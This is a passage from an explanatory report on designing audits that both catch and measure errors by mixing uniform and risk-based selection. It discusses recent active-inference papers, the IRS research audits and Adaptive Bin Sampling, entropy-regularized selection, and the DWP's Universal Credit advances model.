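Some of the papers published in 2026 fix the share. In *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) use a linear mixture with a uniform share of 0.3, although they call it trimming. They estimate quantities that depend on pairs or larger sets of cases, such as how often a classifier ranks a positive case above a negative one. The weight of a pair is the product of two weights, so extreme weights do even more damage to these estimates. A share of 0.3 limits a single weight to 3.3 times the uniform weight, and the weight of a pair to 11 times its uniform value. They did not tune the share in their experiments, but they suggest using the method of Li and colleagues to do so.

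Others found that the best share can be much larger. Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès, who introduced active inference in 2024, used a default of 0.5. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) reran that method with other shares on the Pew survey, politeness ratings, wine reviews and artificial data. Purely uniform selection gave intervals about as narrow as the default, and often narrower.

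A bad score could explain this, but so could a lack of room for improvement. With accurate error rates, the best rule multiplies the variance of uniform selection by roughly

$$\frac{\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sqrt{e_i}\right)^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e_i}.$$

If a model is wrong on 16% of the cases in one half and 25% in the other, the factor is 0.99, and even a perfect selection rule saves only about 1% of the reviews. In the worked example, the error rates differ a hundredfold and the factor is 0.47. The results of Sfyraki and Wang are therefore a reason not to expect much from a score that separates cases only weakly, but they are less relevant to audits in which errors are rare and concentrated. Sfyraki and Wang also prove that, among rules that ignore the score of the case at hand, a constant chance of review is best in the long run.

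Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, show that the best uniform share depends heavily on the rule that uniform selection is mixed with. Their method, OPAL, learns a smooth curve that turns a model's uncertainty into a chance of review, chosen to minimise the estimated variance of the final result. They ran a simulation that compared how common an outcome was in two groups. For each of 20 review budgets, they tried a range of uniform shares on a labelled pilot sample and kept the one with the lowest simulated variance. The median best share was 0.75 for selection in proportion to uncertainty and 0.05 for OPAL's rule, which needed a share of no more than 0.1 at 17 of the 20 budgets.

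The worked example has the same pattern. The best uniform share is 0.85 for the original plan and almost zero for an accurate square-root rule. Ma and Candès regard their tuning procedure as a diagnostic because a small or unrepresentative pilot can give a noisy result that does not carry over to the real population. They also note that uniform reviews can be wasteful when the best rule is very uneven.

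Fixing the number of reviews also helps, but a sensible uniform share is still needed. Many active inference methods use a separate random draw to decide whether to review each case, so the number of reviews varies. Skalnes and Oberst (2026) prove in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* that, in large samples, reviewing a fixed number of cases with the same selection chances never increases the variance of the estimate. The reduction depends on how strongly the estimate varies with the number of reviews. In the worked example, it would be less than 1% under both the original plan and uniform selection. The proof assumes that every case's chance of review stays above some minimum. They also found that uniform selection can be more precise than a fixed-size risk-based sample when the predictions used for selection are very bad.

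## Can one audit both catch errors and measure them?

A defensive mixture both catches errors and measures them in the worked example, but that example is invented. The closest test on real data comes from Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). They used IRS records to test whether a single selection rule could replace two separate audit programmes.

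### The tax service's two programmes

The IRS's National Research Program selects tax returns at random within groups defined by income and tax credits, and examiners check almost every line. The IRS uses the results to help estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time. Operational audits aim to collect unpaid tax, so they concentrate on risky returns and examine only particular issues. The IRS chooses these returns partly by using a score trained on the research audits. When Henderson and colleagues wrote, the IRS did not use operational results to estimate misreported individual income or to train the score.

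The research programme shrank from about 14,200 returns for tax year 2015 to 3,400 for 2016, and officials expected about 4,000 a year from then on, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office. The programme also now has two arms. For tax year 2021, the IRS drew 1,500 returns from the whole population and another 2,500 from those that its machine-learning models rated likely to yield a large tax change. Even the first arm is not uniform, because the IRS groups returns by how much it might learn from them about new kinds of misreporting and then draws at random within each group.

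Officials told GAO that the smaller sample would make the tax gap estimate more uncertain. They were exploring ways to add operational audits to the sample. The follow-up page for GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) shows that the IRS had only partly documented its plan for evaluating the new selection method. In May 2025, officials said they had paused work on a process for validating the models.

IRS enforcement has also shrunk. The agency lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and audit revenue fell from about $10 billion to $6.5 billion, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026). Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections* reports that the IRS started 30% fewer audits of individuals.

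Nobody outside the IRS can yet see how the new research sample affects the tax gap estimate. The latest projections, for tax year 2022, still rely on audits of returns from 2014–2016, and the IRS has delayed the update due in autumn 2025 (Johnson, *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*). GAO's *Tax Fraud* (September 2026) still treats 2022 as the latest year with an estimate of total tax owed.

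### Adaptive Bin Sampling

The selection rule that Henderson and colleagues designed, Adaptive Bin Sampling, selects some returns outright and the rest at random:

1. A model trained on earlier audits predicts how much extra tax each return would yield.
2. The rule selects the returns with the highest predictions. In the two best settings, this used 80% of the budget, or 480 of 600 audits.
3. A curve converts the remaining predictions into scores. A steep curve exaggerates the differences between returns, and a flat one makes the scores nearly equal.
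4. The rule sorts the returns into bins with similar scores. Each bin's chance of selection is proportional to its average score.
5. A "trim" setting raises that chance to a minimum, which was 2.5% or 5% in the best settings. (This is a kind of probability floor, not weight trimming.)
6. For each remaining audit, the rule draws a bin using these chances and then draws a return uniformly from that bin.

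If the rule makes $m$ random selections, a return in bin $h$ has the inclusion probability

$$\pi_i = \frac{m\,b_h}{N_h},$$

where $b_h$ is the bin's chance in each draw and $N_h$ is the number of returns in it. A return selected outright has a weight of one.

The trim limits the weights less than a defensive mixture does, because the minimum doesn't depend on the size of the bin. With 120 random selections, a bin at the 2.5% minimum gets three audits on average. If that bin held half of the roughly 11,000 returns available each year, each audited return in it would have a weight of about 1,900, compared with about 19 under uniform selection.

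The same settings would work badly in the worked example. The organisation would review 1,600 high-risk decisions outright and make 400 random selections. If the scores equalled the error rates, each random selection would have about a 1% chance of coming from the low-risk bin, and a trim of 5% would raise the bin's expected number of reviews to only 20. Each low-risk error found would then add 49,000 to the estimate, and the standard deviation would be about 6,900 errors, more than twice the original audit's. Even with the best division of the 400 random selections, the standard deviation would be about 1,820, compared with 1,220 for a uniform audit.

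### What the tax study found

Henderson and colleagues treated the research audits for 2006–2014 as the whole population because their results were already known. In each of 20 repetitions, every rule selected 600 returns per year from the same random 80% of that year's returns, a sample of more than 10,000. Results became available after a year's delay, so all the rules selected at random for the first two years.

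The table shows the total extra tax found. It also shows the bias and standard deviation of the estimated average misreporting, both as percentages of the true average. The last column counts audits that changed the tax by less than $200.

| Selection and source of the estimate | Tax found | Bias | Standard deviation | Audits with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
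| 10% random, random part only | $41.3M | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| 20% random, random part only | $38.7M | not given | 29.9% | not given |
| 40% random, random part only | $33.1M | not given | 20.6% | not given |
| Adaptive, 2.5% trim, weighted | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive, 5% trim, weighted | $40.5M | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Greedy (highest predictions), model | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
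| 10% random, model | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |

Adaptive selection found more than three times as much tax as random selection, and its estimates were close to unbiased. It also did better than the simpler plan of auditing mostly the riskiest returns and estimating from a small random part. With the 5% trim, it found more tax than the plan with a 20% random part, and its estimates had a smaller standard deviation. The plan with a 10% random part had a 4.3% bias, but this could easily be chance, since an estimate from about 60 random audits is valid in theory but varies a lot.

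Adaptive selection increases variance more than the paper's text suggests, because the text reports ratios of standard deviations as ratios of variance. With the 5% trim, the standard deviation, not the variance, is 1.7 times that of a random sample. The variance is therefore about 2.8 times as large, and the 600 adaptive audits give an estimate only about as precise as 215 random ones would. The same error understates the improvement over the plan with a 10% random part. The text reports variance reductions of 16% and 35% for the two adaptive settings, but the table implies about 31% and 57%.

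Some of that gain may come from using more audits rather than from the bins. The adaptive estimate uses every audit, while the estimate from the random part alone leaves out the findings from the other 540. A fairer comparison would be with a plain mixture that also used both parts, but the study does not report one separately.

The model-based estimates had the lowest total error. With a 10% random part, their root mean squared error was 10.5% of the true average, compared with 26.8% for adaptive selection with the 5% trim and about 13% for a fully random sample. The model-based estimates draw on several years of audits, while the adaptive estimate uses only the current year's. Henderson and colleagues still preferred the adaptive estimate, because a model-based one is not guaranteed to be unbiased. That preference is reasonable for an official statistic, but an organisation that only wants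 a rough internal figure might choose the model-based estimate.

### Why the results may not carry over

Misreporting was far more common in the tax data than errors are in the worked example. Even random audits changed the tax by $200 or more 47% of the time, while only 0.3% of decisions in the example are wrong. The uniform weight is also smaller in the tax data, at about 19 when 600 of roughly 11,000 returns are selected, compared with 500 in the example. A method that keeps the weights tolerable in the tax data may therefore fail where errors are rare.

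The population was also unusual because it was itself a sample. The IRS had deliberately overrepresented some kinds of return, so the average adjustment for 2014 was $5,024 before weighting and $1,218 after. Henderson and colleagues used the IRS's weights to estimate the average but not to select returns. They acknowledge that the results might differ in a larger population.

The study also measured an amount of money rather than a yes-or-no verdict. Amounts, like the weights of Basu's elephants, can be easier to predict than individual errors, which favours unequal selection. Henderson and colleagues capped the largest 1% of adjustments to stabilise the predictions, which probably made the estimates look steadier than they would with uncapped amounts.

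The best settings came from a search that compared 480 combinations on five subsets of the same years' data. An organisation planning its first audit would have no earlier results on which to run such a search. Later years might also have favoured different settings, although the authors found similar patterns with a budget of 1,000 audits.

Finally, taxpayers can change their behaviour when audit rules change, and the study did not model this. An automated system doesn't try to evade review, though people may learn which applications or uploads it lets through.

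### Replacing the bins with a formula

Several of the same researchers then looked for a simpler rule. The obvious approach is to maximise the tax found minus a penalty for the estimate's variance. But that variance depends on the chance that each pair of cases enters the sample together, which makes the calculation intractable. Chugg, Henderson and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy Regularization for Population Estimation*, replaced the variance with entropy, a measure of how evenly a rule spreads its selection chances. For a single draw, their rule maximises

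$$\sum_i q_i\,\hat{r}_i - \beta\sum_i q_i\log q_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the chance of selecting case $i$, $\hat{r}_i$ is its predicted value and $\beta$ sets the importance of evenness. The solution is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\hat{r}_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{\hat{r}_j/\beta}}.$$

A large $\beta$ makes selection nearly uniform, and a small one concentrates it on the cases with the highest predictions. A variant pulls the selection probabilities towards being proportional to predicted value instead of uniform. To select many cases at once, the researchers multiplied each case's probability by the number of reviews and selected every case for which the result was at least one. They drew the rest with a fast method that approximately matches the intended probabilities, and the mismatch shrinks as the number of reviews grows.

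They tested both versions on four public datasets covering two US population surveys, voter turnout and insurance claims. For the same value found, both versions usually gave more precise weighted estimates than Adaptive Bin Sampling, except sometimes when that value was low. The weighted estimates also stayed close to unbiased, while estimates from the model alone had the most bias.

However, the weights are very sensitive to $\beta$. The ratio of the largest selection chance to the smallest is

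$$e^{(\hat{r}_{\max}-\hat{r}_{\min})/\beta},$$

so halving $\beta$ squares it. In the worked example, with predictions equal to the error rates, a $\beta$ of about 0.026 gives the same split as the half-uniform mixture and a largest weight of 951. Halving it leaves only about 45 low-risk reviews, each with a weight of about 22,000. An organisation using this rule would still need a uniform share or a probability floor to guarantee a limit.

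### A welfare department's random control group

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also combines targeted and random checks. People who claim Universal Credit, a benefit for those on low incomes or out of work, can request an advance before their first payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a model that scores these requests for fraud risk and refers the high-risk ones to staff, who decide whether to pay. Staff also receive a stratified random control group of requests. They see no risk rating and do not know whether the model referred a request, which should keep them from judging flagged requests more harshly.

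DWP publishes one main result from this comparison. In 2024–25, the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as the control group. The department withholds the number of referrals, and without that number or the fraud rate in each group, outsiders can't estimate how much fraud the model misses. It could be most of it. If the model flagged one request in ten, and flagged requests were three times as likely as the average request to be fraudulent, they would contain only 30% of the fraud. (In the worked example, high-risk decisions are about 34 times as likely as the average decision to be wrong.)

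Other figures suggest that the model catches few cases. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, but staff rejected only about 7,000 high-risk requests over three years. The direct saving was less than £5 million.

The control group could also reveal whether the model misses more fraud among some groups of claimants than others. The fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), instead compares how often the model flagged each group and how often staff confirmed the flags. These measures cannot detect fraud among requests that the model rated as safe. The assessment found that the model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff rejected flagged requests from both at equivalent rates. DWP decided to retrain the model, partly for this reason.

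DWP uses separate samples of benefit claims for its official estimates of fraud and error. These samples covered 91% of benefit spending in 2025–26, according to the *DWP Report on Accounts* (2026) by NAO, the UK's public spending auditor. But official estimates for a small part of the system can be very uncertain. The estimate for advances in 2024–25 was between £0 and £60 million, or up to 7.5% of their £0.8 billion total value. A large enough control group among the advances could narrow that range.

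### Separate samples or one combined sample

Separate samples are simpler to run and explain. The share of errors in the uniform sample estimates the overall error rate without weights, and the people who choose risky cases can use their judgement or change priorities at any time without affecting that estimate. In a combined sample, such changes are safe only if the organisation knows every case's chance of selection.

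The two kinds of review may also differ in depth. An operational tax audit that finds nothing wrong with one deduction does not show that the rest of the return is correct, so adding it to the research audits could make misreporting look rarer than it is. Even thorough audits miss a lot. According to GAO, the IRS's estimate of the tax individuals underreport rose from $145 billion to $278 billion a year after it corrected for misreporting that examiners fail to detect. Inconsistent or incomplete reviewing can therefore matter more than the selection rule.

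The argument for combining the samples is that using separate ones to catch errors and to measure them wastes information. In the worked example, estimating from the uniform half alone gives three times the variance of the combined estimate. In the tax study, training a risk model on the random cases alone lowered the tax found by between $1.3 million and $6.2 million.

Budget pressure does not clearly favour either approach. A separate research sample catches relatively few errors for its cost, so managers may be tempted to cut it. The IRS reduced its own by about three quarters, partly to save money. Managers can also shrink the random part of a combined audit, but the IRS did the opposite for tax year 2020. Because of a pandemic backlog, it dropped the 2,500 targeted research audits and kept the 1,500 drawn from the whole population.

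An organisation can keep most of the advantages of both approaches if it makes two separate random draws, one uniform and one risk-based, and has the same reviewers apply the same standard to all the cases. As at DWP, reviewers should not know how a case was chosen. The organisation can then publish two estimates, one from the uniform cases alone and one from all the cases, using weights that reflect both draws. A large gap between the estimates might reveal a mistake in the selection probabilities. In the worked example, however, the estimates would typically differ by about 1,400 errors by chance alone, so a single audit would reveal only a serious mistake.

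### The burden on people who did nothing wrong

Random selection leads to more audits of people whose cases are in order than targeting does. In the tax study, about 319 of every 600 random audits ended with no change, compared with about 230 of every 600 adaptive ones. Targeting therefore spared about 90 people per 600 audits, but more than a third of the adaptive audits still ended with no change.

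When errors are rare, almost every review confirms a correct decision, whatever the selection rule. In the worked example, the original audit reviews 1,810 correct decisions and the half-uniform audit reviews 1,902, or 5% more. The audits differ more in whose correct decisions they review. The chance of review for a correct high-risk decision falls from 9.5% to 4.9%, while the chance for a correct low-risk decision rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. Some people would consider that fairer, since the half-uniform audit puts less scrutiny on people who merely resemble those with errors in their cases.

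The harm also depends on what a review involves. A taxpayer may have to produce records and spend many hours on an audit. DWP found that legitimate claimants whose requests its model had flagged waited a median of one day longer for their advance. Rechecking a file after the decision has taken effect may not require contact with the person, in which case the main burden of a uniform share is the reviewers' time.

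Random review can also benefit people who follow the rules by discouraging others from breaking them. Henderson and colleagues point out that people who know they will never face an audit may stop complying. They did not try to measure this effect, and they describe the evidence on whether audits deter evasion as mixed.
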